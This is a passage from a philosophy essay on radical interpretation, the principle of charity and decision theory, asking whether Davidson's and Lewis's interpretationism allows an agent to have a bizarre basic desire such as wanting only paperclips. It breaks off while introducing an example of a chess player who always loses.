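# Radical Interpretation, Charity and the Ascription of Bizarre Preferences

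## What it means to say that interpretation fixes what an agent wants

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means from facts that do not mention beliefs, desires or meanings. Philosophers took it up in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly to ask what these are. One answer, interpretationism, is that an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation ascribes to it. The best interpretation is the one that makes most sense of the agent's behaviour and inner organisation taken together. Interpretationists usually add a principle of charity, according to which the best interpretation tends to make the agent largely right and reasonable in its beliefs and desires.

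This view is in tension with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Its axioms restrict how an agent's preferences relate to one another, but not what they are about. An agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist can satisfy every axiom. But this doesn't settle whether anything, including a person, animal or machine, could count as having those preferences. If interpretationism is true and charity is part of it, perhaps nothing could.

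### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Preferences are comparative, so to prefer tea to coffee is to rank tea above coffee. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, so tea might get 2 and coffee 1. Preferences are coherent when they satisfy certain axioms. The most familiar is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* gives an example of practical irrationality in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A) would make u(A) greater than itself.

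A representation theorem shows that whenever preferences meet certain conditions, some assignment of numbers captures them exactly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s, for preferences among gambles. Besides transitivity they required that the agent can compare any two gambles; that if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B; and that mixing two gambles with the same third one, at the same odds, never changes which of them is better. An agent who meets these conditions ranks gambles by their expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

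EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The agent prefers gamble L to gamble M exactly when EU(L) is greater than EU(M). These preferences determine the utility function u except for its zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures on different scales.

The converse of the theorem also holds, and it gives rise to the puzzle about paperclips. If we assign numbers to outcomes in any way, however odd, and rank gambles by their average number, the ranking will meet all the theorem's conditions. An agent whose utility function is the number of paperclips therefore has preferences as coherent as anyone's, even though it prefers an even chance of 30 paperclips or none, which averages 15, to a certainty of 10, whatever else happens to anyone in either case. The theorem takes preferences as given, so it does not explain how a physical thing comes to have one set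 of preferences rather than another.

A basic desire, or final goal, is a desire for something for its own sake. A man with a headache wants the pain to stop as an end, and wants an aspirin as a means to it. The imagined agent has a basic desire for paperclips, whereas an office manager wants them as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about basic desires, and holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

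The other distinction is between two kinds of rationality. Structural rationality requires attitudes to fit together, whatever they are about. A woman is structurally irrational if she intends to catch the noon train and believes that she must leave at eleven to catch it, but has no intention of leaving at eleven. Substantive rationality requires responding correctly to reasons, so it limits what attitudes may be about. David Hume imagined someone who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. That preference may fit with everything else the man thinks, but a believer in substantive rationality will still say that he has gone wrong. Hume himself denied that the preference was contrary to reason. The axioms of decision theory are requirements of structural rationality. Ludwig describes practical rationality mainly as getting what one most wants in the light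 of one's beliefs, and adds the evaluation of ultimate ends only as a controversial extra. If a charitable interpreter has to find only structural rationality in an agent, the lover of paperclips meets the requirement.

### A claim about what makes ascriptions true

Interpretationism is a claim about what makes an ascription true, and not only about how people arrive at it. This is stronger than saying that people interpret each other, since nobody supposes that a detective who infers a motive from a suspect's movements creates the motive by inferring it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* makes the same distinction in describing W. V. O. Quine, the American philosopher who began this line of work. Quine's scepticism about meaning is "constitutive", in that he thought there is nothing to discover about meaning beyond what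 the evidence of behaviour settles, rather than that meanings are hard to discover.

An agent can have a best interpretation that no one has ever produced, just as a scatter of points on a graph has a best-fitting line whether or not anyone draws it. An agent can therefore have a mind without anyone actually interpreting it. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, discusses the philosopher John Heil's objection that if my beliefs depend on your interpreting me, and your ability to interpret depends on someone's interpreting you, the process could never start. The objection fails if "interpretation" means little more than "theory", as Gibson takes it to mean in this context.

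One argument for the stronger claim starts from measurement. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson observed that nobody can assign lengths to objects unless "longer than" is transitive among them. If someone seems to find that rod A is longer than B, B is longer than C, and C is longer than A, she may doubt her test or decide that the rods are not rigid. If she gives up transitivity, she no longer has a use for the notion of length. Davidson thought belief and desire were similar. An interpreter can ascribe an attitude to someone only within a workable theory of his beliefs, desires, intentions and decisions together, because each attitude gets its content from its relations to the others. To illustrate this, Davidson tried defining a belief by behavior alone. Suppose that believing there is life on Mars consisted in making the sound "Yes" after hearing "Is there life on Mars?" The definition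 works only for someone who understands English and who made the sound intentionally, as a reply, and every attempt to repair the definition adds another mental condition.

Some philosophers do not accept that content depends on the whole pattern. *Three Views of Language* describes a position on which an agent's beliefs get their content from representations in the agent's own idiolect or "language of thought", an inner system of symbols. On this position, philosophers can explain the content of those symbols without mentioning the meanings of any public language. Causal theories offer one such explanation, that an inner symbol means *paperclip* because paperclips cause it to occur under the right conditions. Theories of biological function appeal instead to what the mechanism that produces the symbol is for. On such a theory, a state in a frog's brain represents flies because producing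 that state when flies were about helped the frog's ancestors to eat.

The difference matters a great deal for strange desires. Suppose that an agent contains a symbol with the right causal link to paperclips, and that the symbol sits in whatever part of the agent stores its goals and steers its movements. A causal theorist can then say that the agent wants paperclips, without asking whether this is a sensible thing to want. An interpretationist treats the causal link as one piece of evidence among many, which could be overridden by an interpretation that made better sense of the whole. The causal theorist must still explain what makes a stored symbol a goal rather than, say, a forecast. The natural answer appeals to how the state combines with others to produce action. This concedes to the interpretationist that being a goal depends partly on a pattern of relations among states, but not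 that the goal has to be good.

### Charity, from names to whole minds

The phrase "principle of charity" comes from N. L. Wilson's *Substances without Substrata* (1959), where the principle had the modest purpose of explaining how a name gets its reference. In Wilson's example, as set out by Siantonas (2023), a man called Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute, and was married to Boudica. One individual in the universe fits the first four descriptions, and another fits only the last. Wilson's rule is to choose the individual who makes the largest number of Charles's statements true, so "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar and Charles is wrong about the marriage.

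The rule counts truths regardless of how Charles came by them. As Siantonas points out, he might have memorised eight sentences as a boy, half of them false, and by luck forgotten most of the false ones. It also presupposes that the interpreter already understands the rest of Charles's vocabulary, and it has nothing to do with what he wants.

Charity reached a wider audience through "Translation and Meaning", the second chapter of Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), which quotes Wilson in a footnote. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from the speakers' assent and dissent. A word counts as "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent. A word counts as "and" if speakers assent to the compound just when they assent to both parts. Given these tests, if a translator reports that the speakers accept sentences of the form "p and not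 p", the translation is at fault, because their acceptance of the compound was itself evidence against translating the words that way. Listeners interpret speakers of their own language in the same way. When an English speaker answers a question with "Yes and no", they assume that he is taking the question in two senses. Quine's general maxim was that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation".

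Commentators disagree about how strong this principle is. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, argues that Wilson meant charity as part of what determines reference and that Quine turned it into a common-sense rule of thumb. Siantonas leans the same way, comparing Quine's reasoning to Hume's on miracles, in which we accept the less unlikely of two unlikely things, here a translator's slip rather than a whole tribe's logical blunder. Gibson reads Quine's charity as constitutive. Quine's words "less likely" favour Jackman. But a translation can only be likely or unlikely to be wrong if there is something for it to be wrong about, and Quine denied that there are facts of meaning behind the evidence, which is a reason to side with Gibson on Quine's position as a whole. The disagreement matters for the question about paperclips because a rule of thumb could at most make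 "it wants only paperclips" a poor guess about some agent, while a constitutive principle could make it false.

Davidson extended the principle from translation to the whole of a person's mind. His interpreter starts with the sentences a speaker holds true. If Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining around him and not otherwise, the interpreter may conclude that the sentence means that it is raining, but only by assuming that Kurt is usually right about the weather. Without some such assumption, the interpreter could assign any meaning to any sentence and offset it with an equally odd belief. In *Mental Events* Davidson brought in desire. He wrote that when we try to make sense of a man, we look for an account on which the man is consistent, believes what is true and is "a lover of the good", all by our own standards.

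Davidson had an argument for attributing consistency and true belief to a speaker, but it is hard to find a matching argument for attributing love of the good. He argued that error needs a background of true belief, because too much confusion leaves nothing for the person to be confused about. Ludwig gives the example of a woman who believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer. Nobody would ascribe that belief to her unless she also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space in them, and much else of the kind. Someone who wants paperclips must likewise know a fair amount about paperclips, but it is not obvious that she must also want a number of good things. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Donald Davidson* presents love of the good as a condition on understanding another's speech at all, on a par with rationality and true belief, but *Mental Events* gives no separate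 defence of it. Davidson later divided charity into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence, and neither, as Ludwig explains them, requires a speaker's ultimate ends to be good.

If "a lover of the good" means someone who wants what is good by our standards, the phrase places a substantive constraint on what people can want. On a milder reading, it means only someone who wants what he himself takes to be good, and the lover of paperclips could be that. Davidson's remark about our own standards is evidence against the milder reading.

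Gibson distinguishes two parts of the constraint in Davidson's early papers. On the maximisation principle, the interpreter must prefer the interpretation that makes the agent most rational and most often right. On the threshold principle, a creature has no attitudes at all unless some interpretation makes it largely rational and right. Maximisation rules out a bizarre desire only when a less bizarre one fits the same facts. The threshold principle can rule it out even without such a rival, if it leaves the agent as a whole too unreasonable to have a mind. Davidson did not say where the threshold lies. He also allowed that several interpretations may be equally acceptable compromises, with "no objective grounds for choice" between them, and in that case there may be no fact about which of two things an agent wants.

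Gibson rejects charity as a condition on having a mind. He argues that psychology could discover a component of the mind, something like Freud's id, that has wishes and pursues them in thoroughly irrational ways. The argument requires only that Freud's theory might have been right. A defender of charity can reply that the principle applies to persons and not to their parts, though Gibson considers and disputes this. Even if he is right, showing that a mostly reasonable human being could have such a component falls short of showing that a whole agent could have one bizarre goal.

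### Grandy's principle of humanity

In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy proposed a replacement for the principle of charity, at least in Quine's form. He thought that people interpret one another mainly to predict and explain behaviour, and that they do this by asking what they themselves would do with the other person's beliefs and desires. Decision theory could not replace this method, he thought, because in practice nobody has the complete list of attitudes it would need. But using oneself as a model works only if the other person's mind runs roughly as one's own does. Grandy therefore proposed the principle of humanity, which requires the relations that an interpreter ascribes among someone's beliefs, desires and the world to be "as similar to our own as possible".

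Grandy's example is a man called Paul, who has just arrived at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who is not a philosopher. The only guest who really has a martini is a philosopher out in the garden, where Paul has never been. An interpreter trying to maximise truth will take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden, because that makes his remark true. Grandy takes Paul to be wrong about the man in front of him, because nothing could explain his having an opinion about the man in the garden. Grandy preferred "an explicable falsehood" to "a mysterious truth". Gibson retells the case with a misheard name in place of the drink, with the same verdict.

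The principles of charity and humanity give different interpretations when a speaker's mistake is natural. LSE's *How Should We Interpret Dead Philosophers?* mentions a seventeenth-century woman who accuses her neighbour of being a witch. Her mistake is natural if belief in witches was reasonable at the time, given what the authorities and the scientific and religious books taught. An interpreter who tries to make as many of the woman's statements true as possible has a reason to find another meaning for "witch" that is true of the neighbour. An interpreter who follows humanity takes "witch" to mean witch and the accusation to be false.

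Errors of reasoning raise a similar issue. In an experiment that Ludwig describes, students see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, and must turn over only those needed to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right cards are E and 4, but many students turn over E and 5. Ludwig, defending charity, suggests that they may have taken the rule to imply its converse, which would give them a reason to check the 5. Grandy's interpreter can look for such a reason too, but she needs one less, because people like her make this mistake.

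The gap between Davidson and Grandy over belief later narrowed. Gibson documents how Davidson increasingly allowed for "intelligible error" and eventually agreed with David Lewis, another leading interpretationist, that charity aims to make a speaker intelligible rather than to make him agree with the interpreter. They still differ in that Davidson's interpreter measures errors against the norms of good reasoning, while Grandy's can measure them against how people actually think.

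Charity and humanity differ more over desires than over beliefs, and Grandy's example does not cover desires. A man brought up in a blood feud might want to kill a stranger over an insult to his grandfather. An interpreter who follows charity has to see him as a lover of the good, so she will look for a better motive, such as concern for his family's safety, and may attribute it to him even if he doesn't have it. An interpreter who follows humanity can accept the desire for revenge as it stands, because she can see how someone with that upbringing would come to have it.

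The principle of humanity can also be less permissive than the principle of charity, because it judges an agent by its likeness to us. Taken literally, it counts against any agent whose wants arise in ways that human wants never do, even if the agent's beliefs are accurate and its choices are consistent. No human upbringing leads to caring only about paperclips, so if an agent seemed to care only about them, an interpreter would have reason to look for another account of what it wants. On a looser reading, an agent's attitudes need only make sense given its particular history, so the way someone built the agent might be enough to explain such a desire.

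## Karl, known only as a physical system

Grandy's interpreter already knew a good deal about Paul, including what most of his words meant. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) instead imagined a man called Karl about whom we know every physical fact and nothing else. We know how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, what the particles in his body are doing and have done, and how his body would have behaved in other circumstances. From this we have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean.

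Lewis was asking what makes it true that Karl wants one thing and not another. The observer who knows every physical fact is only a way to dramatise this question. Lewis presupposed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean.

We need constraints to get from the physical facts to the mental ones, and Lewis found them in common sense. Everyone who deals with people has a rough theory of how beliefs and desires relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. Lewis thought this theory defines its own terms, so something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires if it more or less conforms to the theory. Whether human beings have such systems is a further, empirical question, though nobody seriously doubts that they do. Discoveries in brain science could not add to the constraints, because anyone who used them that way would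 no longer be talking about beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

### Rationalization and Charity

Lewis listed six constraints, and four of them concern language. One requires the rules that give Karl's sentences their meanings to be finite and preferably simple. Rationalization and Charity bear most directly on what Karl wants.

Rationalization requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good thing to do. More exactly, his actual behaviour should have an expected utility at least as high as that of any other way he could behave at that moment. "Behaviour" here means bodily movement. The physical facts include the path Karl's fingers take across a cheque, but not that he is signing it, since nobody can sign a cheque without intending to.

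Rationalization alone rules out very little, because an interpreter who is free to adjust Karl's beliefs can use almost any desire to explain almost any movement. Karl may have raised his arm because he wants a taxi and believes that one is coming. But he would have had just as good a reason to raise it if he wanted to insult the moon and believed that raising an arm insults it.

Charity removes most of these alternatives. It requires us to interpret Karl as believing and desiring what we think he ought to, since we have no better opinion to go by. Lewis considered a crude version, on which we give Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints allow it. He then improved it to allow for differences in history by requiring a single method of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. This version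 is close to Grandy's principle of humanity, because it lets Karl make the mistakes we would have made in his place.

The requirement on desires has the same form. A single system of basic values must yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his. So where Karl's desires differ from ours, the difference should come from his beliefs. Suppose Karl spends his evenings burying coins in the garden. If he believes the banks are about to fail, then a wish for security, which we share, explains this. But if he wants coins to be underground for its own sake, nothing in our values explains his desire.

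This holds only approximately, because upbringing also affects basic values. Lewis wrote that Karl "may or may not have learned" to like raw eel. Common sense includes no exact account of how far training can change what people care about, so Lewis advised against applying the principle too strictly.

A basic desire for paperclips is much further from our values than a taste for eel, and no belief about the world would lead someone with our basic values to want paperclips for their own sake. On Lewis's 1974 account, the interpreter could therefore ascribe that desire to Karl only if the other constraints strongly favoured it. But Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, points out that the "we" of this principle are human beings, as Karl is, and he thinks that Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires. If Elliott is right, the principle constrains how we interpret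 other people, but a being need not share our values to have desires.

Lewis preferred to settle Karl's attitudes first, using everything Karl does and has perceived and treating his speech as more behaviour, and then to work out what his words mean. Like Davidson, Lewis allowed that several interpretations may be equally good compromises, and he thought the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. He would not accept that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

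### Davidson's route through preferences among sentences

Davidson's interpreter started from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis objected that this ignores what people's other behaviour shows about their beliefs. Davidson later came to think that nobody can tell whether a person holds a sentence true without assuming a lot about what the person wants. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) sets out a method, first published in 1980, for working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together.

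A choice depends on both belief and desire, so it is hard to infer either from the choice alone. A man who pays a high price for a lottery ticket may think his chances are good, or he may just want the prize very badly. Frank Ramsey had shown in the 1920s how to separate the two. He used simple preferences to find a proposition that the agent thinks as likely to be true as false, and then used bets on it to measure everything else. But an interpreter who offers Karl a bet has to know that Karl understands it as a bet, and so must already understand his language. Davidson therefore turned to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which requires only preferences among propositions. He replaced the propositions with sentences that the interpreter does not yet understand.

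The interpreter starts by observing that Karl would rather have one sentence true than another. This preference is already a mental attitude, but Davidson thought an interpreter could detect it without knowing what either sentence means.

Next she looks for the logical connectives, the words that do the work of "and", "or" and "not". In Jeffrey's theory the desirability of a proposition (his word for its utility) is an average over the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, then

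des(A or B) = [prob(A)des(A) + prob(B)des(B)] / [prob(A) + prob(B)]

A tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not", has desirability 0, since nobody gains anything from its being true. Either a sentence or its negation must be true, so the weighted average of their desirabilities is also 0, and they cannot both be above 0 or both below it. If Karl prefers getting a raise to a tautology, he cannot also prefer getting no raise to a tautology.

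Davidson turned this into a test for the connective "not both", from which logicians can define all the others that depend only on truth and falsity. If "not both s and t" is written s ↑ t, then s ↑ s amounts to "not s", and t ↑ (t ↑ t) is a tautology. The interpreter searches Karl's language for a way of joining sentences such that Karl never ranks s and s ↑ s both above t ↑ (t ↑ t) or both below it.

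Rabinowicz's *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* describes two earlier attempts that failed. In one, Davidson looked for the exclusive "or", assuming that the desirability of exactly one of A and B being true must lie between the desirabilities of A and B. The logician Stig Kanger showed him that it need not. Suppose that one of three equally likely states will occur, and that they are worth 0, 2 and 3. If A is true in the first two, its desirability is 1. If B is true in the first and third, its desirability is 1.5. Exactly one of A and B is true in the second and third states, so the desirability of exactly one being true is 2.5.

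The test for "not both" has gaps as well. Rabinowicz points out that a connective meaning "it is impossible that both" could pass it. He thinks the interpreter can deal with this by trial and error. She supposes that she has found "not both" and checks whether the rest of Karl's preferences are then coherent.

Once she has identified the connectives, the interpreter can use a theorem that Jeffrey took from the mathematician Ethan Bolker. This is another representation theorem, but it deals with preferences among propositions and yields probabilities as well as desirabilities. One of its axioms is that when A and B are incompatible and A is preferable to B, "A or B" must rank between them. The theorem also requires that for every consistent proposition there is a stronger consistent one, and that every set of propositions, even an infinite one, has a conjunction. Rabinowicz objects that no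 language has enough sentences to meet both conditions. Davidson's interpreter could at best approximate the theorem's results, and Rabinowicz notes that Davidson never showed that a good approximation was possible.

The interpreter assigns meanings to Karl's sentences last. She treats his simpler sentences much as she treated Kurt's "Es regnet", except that she now knows how confident he is of each one. For sentences further from observation, she looks at what Karl treats as evidence. For example, if he becomes more confident of a sentence about a patter on the roof, he should also become more confident of the one that means it is raining.

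The interpreter learns what Karl wants only at this last step. Until then she knows that he would rather have one string of words true than another. If the strings he ranks highest seem to be about paperclips, she can accept that he wants paperclips or look for a different translation. In a 1985 paper that Rabinowicz quotes, Davidson advised the interpreter to find in the agent needs and values that she shares, or can imagine sharing if she had had his history. This advice is milder than the "lover of the good" of *Mental Events*. It favours a new translation only if she cannot imagine how Karl's history would have led her to care about paperclips.

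### One ranking, two readings of Karl

Even if every step went smoothly, Karl's preferences would not fix his beliefs and desires. Suppose, for example, that Karl has a bet on a coin toss and doesn't care whether it rains. There are four possible worlds, and here are two readings of Karl's attitudes to them.

| World | Probability, first reading | Desirability, first reading | Probability, second reading | Desirability, second reading |
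|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Karl wins, rain | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 2/3 |
| 2. Karl wins, dry | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 2/3 |
| 3. Karl loses, rain | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| 4. Karl loses, dry | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

On the first reading, Karl thinks the coin is fair and minds losing as much as he likes winning. On the second, he thinks he is three times as likely to win as to lose, and he minds losing three times as much as he likes winning.

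Fifteen different propositions about this situation are true in at least one of the four worlds. One of them, that Karl does not lose in dry weather, is true in worlds 1, 2 and 3. On the first reading its desirability is (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25)/0.75, which is 1/3. On the second the numerator is still 0.25, but the proposition's probability is 0.875, so its desirability is 2/7. When the other desirabilities are calculated the same way, the fifteen propositions fall into the same five groups of equal desirability, ranked in the same order, on both readings.

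| Worlds in which the proposition is true | Desirability, first reading | Desirability, second reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1, or 2, or both | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 with one of 3 and 4 | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| One of 1 and 2 with one of 3 and 4; or all four | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 with one of 1 and 2 | −1/3 | −2/5 |
| 3, or 4, or both | −1 | −2 |

Karl's preferences are therefore the same on both readings, even though worlds 1 and 3 are equally likely on the first reading and world 1 is three times as likely as world 3 on the second. The preferences match because each world's probability multiplied by its desirability is the same on both readings, at 0.25 for each of the first two worlds and −0.25 for each of the others.

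The example is one case of a general rule, which Rabinowicz gives following Jeffrey. If probabilities P and desirabilities U represent an agent's preferences, so do

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)  and  P′ = P(cU + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. The number ad − bc must be positive, which keeps the order of preference the same. For every proposition, cU + d must be positive, so that no probability becomes negative. And cU + d must equal 1 for a tautology, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The second reading of Karl comes from the first with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

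When c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the zero point and unit of desirability can change, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Any other value of c changes the probabilities too. With c = 0.9, Karl thinks he is nineteen times as likely to win as to lose, and with c = −0.5, he thinks he is three times as likely to lose as to win. His preferences fit any odds, as long as his desires change to match.

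Davidson knew about this freedom and called it "conceptually and practically appropriate". He thought the indeterminacy of interpretation in general was no more troubling than the choice between grams and ounces. But a stone that weighs twice as much as another in grams also weighs twice as much in ounces. The two readings of Karl differ on whether winning is more likely than losing, which looks like a difference about his mind rather than about units.

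The freedom is also limited, because the transformation never reverses a preference. If an agent ranks worlds by the number of paperclips in them on one reading, it does so on every reading the rule allows. The readings differ in how strongly the agent wants things and how likely it thinks they are. No choice of a, b, c and d will turn a bizarre ranking of worlds into an ordinary one. To get an ordinary ranking, the interpreter has to question whether the agent had those preferences in the first place.

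### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, use the looseness of Jeffrey's theory as part of a general argument against interpretationism. They assume there is a fact about what an agent believes and wants, and ask whether an interpreter could use decision theory to work it out from the physical facts. They argue that every existing theorem fails in at least one of three ways. It leaves the agent's beliefs open (underdetermination), it requires preferences that no actual person comes close to having (inapplicability), or it relies on information that the physical facts do not supply (inaccessibility).

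Jeffrey's theory suffers from underdetermination. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of a woman, Karla, who considers two propositions. One is that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career. The other is the same, but with Copenhagen in place of London. They say she could surely find one likelier than the other, even though her preferences don't determine which. But this holds only if she wants one of the two more than the other, and by enough to make up for the difference in probability. If she doesn't care where it snows, the two propositions are equally desirable to her, so the transformation multiplies both probabilities by the same number and the likelier one stays likelier. Jeffrey's theory therefore leaves fewer comparisons open than they suggest, though worlds 1 and 3 in Karl's case show that the problem is real.

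For Davidson, the problem also affects meaning. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine that one acceptable reading gives Karla's first sentence a probability of 0.6 and her second 0.4, and that another reverses the numbers. If people hold true whatever they find more than 50% likely, Karla holds the first sentence true on one reading and the second on the other. An interpreter who tries to make as many of Karla's beliefs true as possible will then translate her words differently depending on the initial reading.

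One could avoid this problem by supposing that Karla's desires have no upper or lower limit. Then c would have to be 0, since any other value would make cU + d negative for some proposition. Her preferences would therefore fix her probabilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have such desires, and doubt even more that having a mind requires them.

Other decision theories do fix the probabilities, but Leonard Savage's requires the agent to have preferences among all possible acts. These include, for any consequence, an act that produces it whatever happens. A later version by Gaifman and Liu needs only two such acts. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that even one is hard to imagine if its consequence has to be the same whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. People do not have preferences about acts like these, so an interpreter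 who relied on Savage's theory could not interpret them.

The decision theorist James Joyce adds a second relation to Jeffrey's theory, being more confident of one thing than of another. This settles the probabilities, but only by assuming facts about belief that the interpreter was supposed to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences among conditionals. For example, someone might rather learn that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine than that if there is beef there will be beer. An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with white wine or beef with beer and see which she takes, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice the interpreter could offer would reveal Karla's preference between the two conditionals.

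### Fit first, then humanity

Elliott accepts that preferences do not fix beliefs and desires, but denies that Lewis ever thought they did. Lewis said in a letter that his ideas owed much to Ramsey's project of recovering probabilities and utilities from choices, so people understandably connect the two. But in his 1974 paper, Lewis cites Jeffrey's account of decision theory and never appeals to the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem. Elliott stresses that a theorem about a theory can require much more than the theory itself. Karl's preferences about the coin conform perfectly to Jeffrey's theory, although four worlds are far too few for the theorem to apply.

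Elliott also rejects the idea that an interpreter could infer preferences from choices alone. Suppose that Karl is cycling on a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in the same lane. His first preference is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. To find out whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we might ask what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. But Karl would have to discover that he couldn't, and he might then suppose that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. His new belief would have led him to choose the opposite of what he actually prefers.

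So Lewis's interpreter has to consider evidence and choice together. In papers from the 1980s, Lewis did this with what he called "principles of fit", which match a mental state's content to its causes and effects. Elliott reconstructs the main one roughly as follows. A state consists of beliefs P and basic desires U only if any evidence e the person might receive would lead to a new state that (1) consists of the same basic desires and the beliefs P( · | e), the old beliefs revised in the light of e, and (2) causes whatever behaviour has the highest expected utility according to those beliefs and desires.

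Karl's present desires therefore depend partly on what he would do if he saw things he may never see. In Elliott's example, Karl is afraid of clowns if he is in a state that would make him run from red noses and silly shoes, even if the circus never comes to town. The principle is an idealisation, since nobody revises beliefs or calculates utilities perfectly. Elliott insists that Lewis wanted the interpreter to make Karl only as rational as common sense expects people to be, which is imperfectly, rather than as rational as possible.

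Many assignments of belief and desire can fit an agent's behavior equally well. Lewis therefore added principles of humanity, which exclude attitudes that would be unreasonable for someone who has lived the agent's life. They count against some basic desires, such as a craving for a saucer of mud, and some initial opinions about what is likely. They also count against gerrymandered contents, such as a wish for a long life unless one was born on a Monday.

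In the coin example, the principle of fit, as stated, cannot separate the two readings of Karl, but the principle of humanity can. The transformation keeps every proposition in its place in the ranking, including those that combine an outcome with a piece of evidence, so Karl would make the same choices after any evidence on either reading. But suppose he has watched the coin land a hundred times, with heads about half the time. On the second reading, to end up thinking that he was three times as likely to win, he would have had to start with a very odd view of coins. Humanity rules out that starting point and so favours the first reading.

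Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object to any solution of this kind because, to work out what Karl ought to believe, the interpreter must first know what he experiences and what he already believed, which are facts about his mind. Elliott answers that the interpreter can settle all of these facts at once. A state that round things normally cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but a worse one if it does not produce the beliefs and actions we would expect from that experience. Experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions are thus defined in terms of one another, and the physical facts about what reaches Karl's senses and how his body moves constrain the whole system.

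This answers the charge of circularity better than the charge of underdetermination. If fit leaves many readings open, the principle of humanity has to determine which is correct, and Elliott admits that Lewis said very little about what that principle requires. Lewis could always respond to a case of underdetermination by saying that we have missed a constraint, but until someone states the constraint this is only a hope, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it is a foolhardy one.

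The order of the principles also matters for strange desires. In Lewis's 1974 account, Charity and Rationalization had equal priority, so an interpreter could accept some unexplained behaviour to give Karl more sensible desires. In Elliott's reconstruction, fit comes first and humanity mainly breaks ties. An agent could then have a bizarre basic desire if no ordinary one fitted its states equally well. It is hard to say in general whether an ordinary desire would fit equally well, because an interpreter can offset a change in desires with a change in beliefs, and there may be many ties to break.

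### Interpreting Karl's kind

In *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) made another correction. He had asked how the facts about Karl determine what Karl wants, but unless Karl is a unique being, the facts about others like him matter too. Lewis compared him to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Suppose one of them is made with a defect, so that the same state has different effects. If we looked at this calculator alone, we would have no reason to say that it was storing that number, but we still say so because the state stores that number in the model generally.

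In the same way, Karl might want fame even though nothing he does suggests it. He wants it if he is in a state that generally plays the role of a desire for fame in human beings. Elliott traces this idea back to Lewis's first publication, which discussed a completely paralysed man. The man can be in pain without showing any of the usual behaviour, because he is in the same state that causes that behaviour in other people. The interpreter therefore needs a scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states for human beings as a whole, and the best scheme is the one that does best overall, even if it does badly for Karl.

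Lewis felt the force of the objection that what Karl wants should not depend on what happens inside other people, and he offered a compromise. The state itself is in Karl, but it is a desire for fame partly because of its role in others. A state cannot fail to play its usual role in most members of a kind, because its usual role is the one it plays in most of them.

Interpretation by kinds can make it harder to ascribe a bizarre desire to one person. Suppose the state that makes Karl bury coins makes most people save money. If we consider Karl alone, he may seem to want coins underground for its own sake. If we interpret him as a human being, he has the ordinary desire for security, but something has gone wrong with its effects. The answer depends on which kind he belongs to. If human brains differ enough from one another, the relevant kind may include only Karl and the ways he himself might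 have been, and the desire to bury coins becomes plausible again. Lewis accepted that nothing may settle which kind is the right one. We could then credit Karl only with the attitudes that all the competing schemes assign to him or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns.

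## A chess player who keeps losing

Karl's buried coins could come from an odd desire, or from an ordinary desire with odd effects. The same question arises about a man who plays chess at his club every week and always loses. Most people would say that he wants to win and plays badly. But perhaps he wants to lose and plays well, in the sense that his moves get him what he wants.

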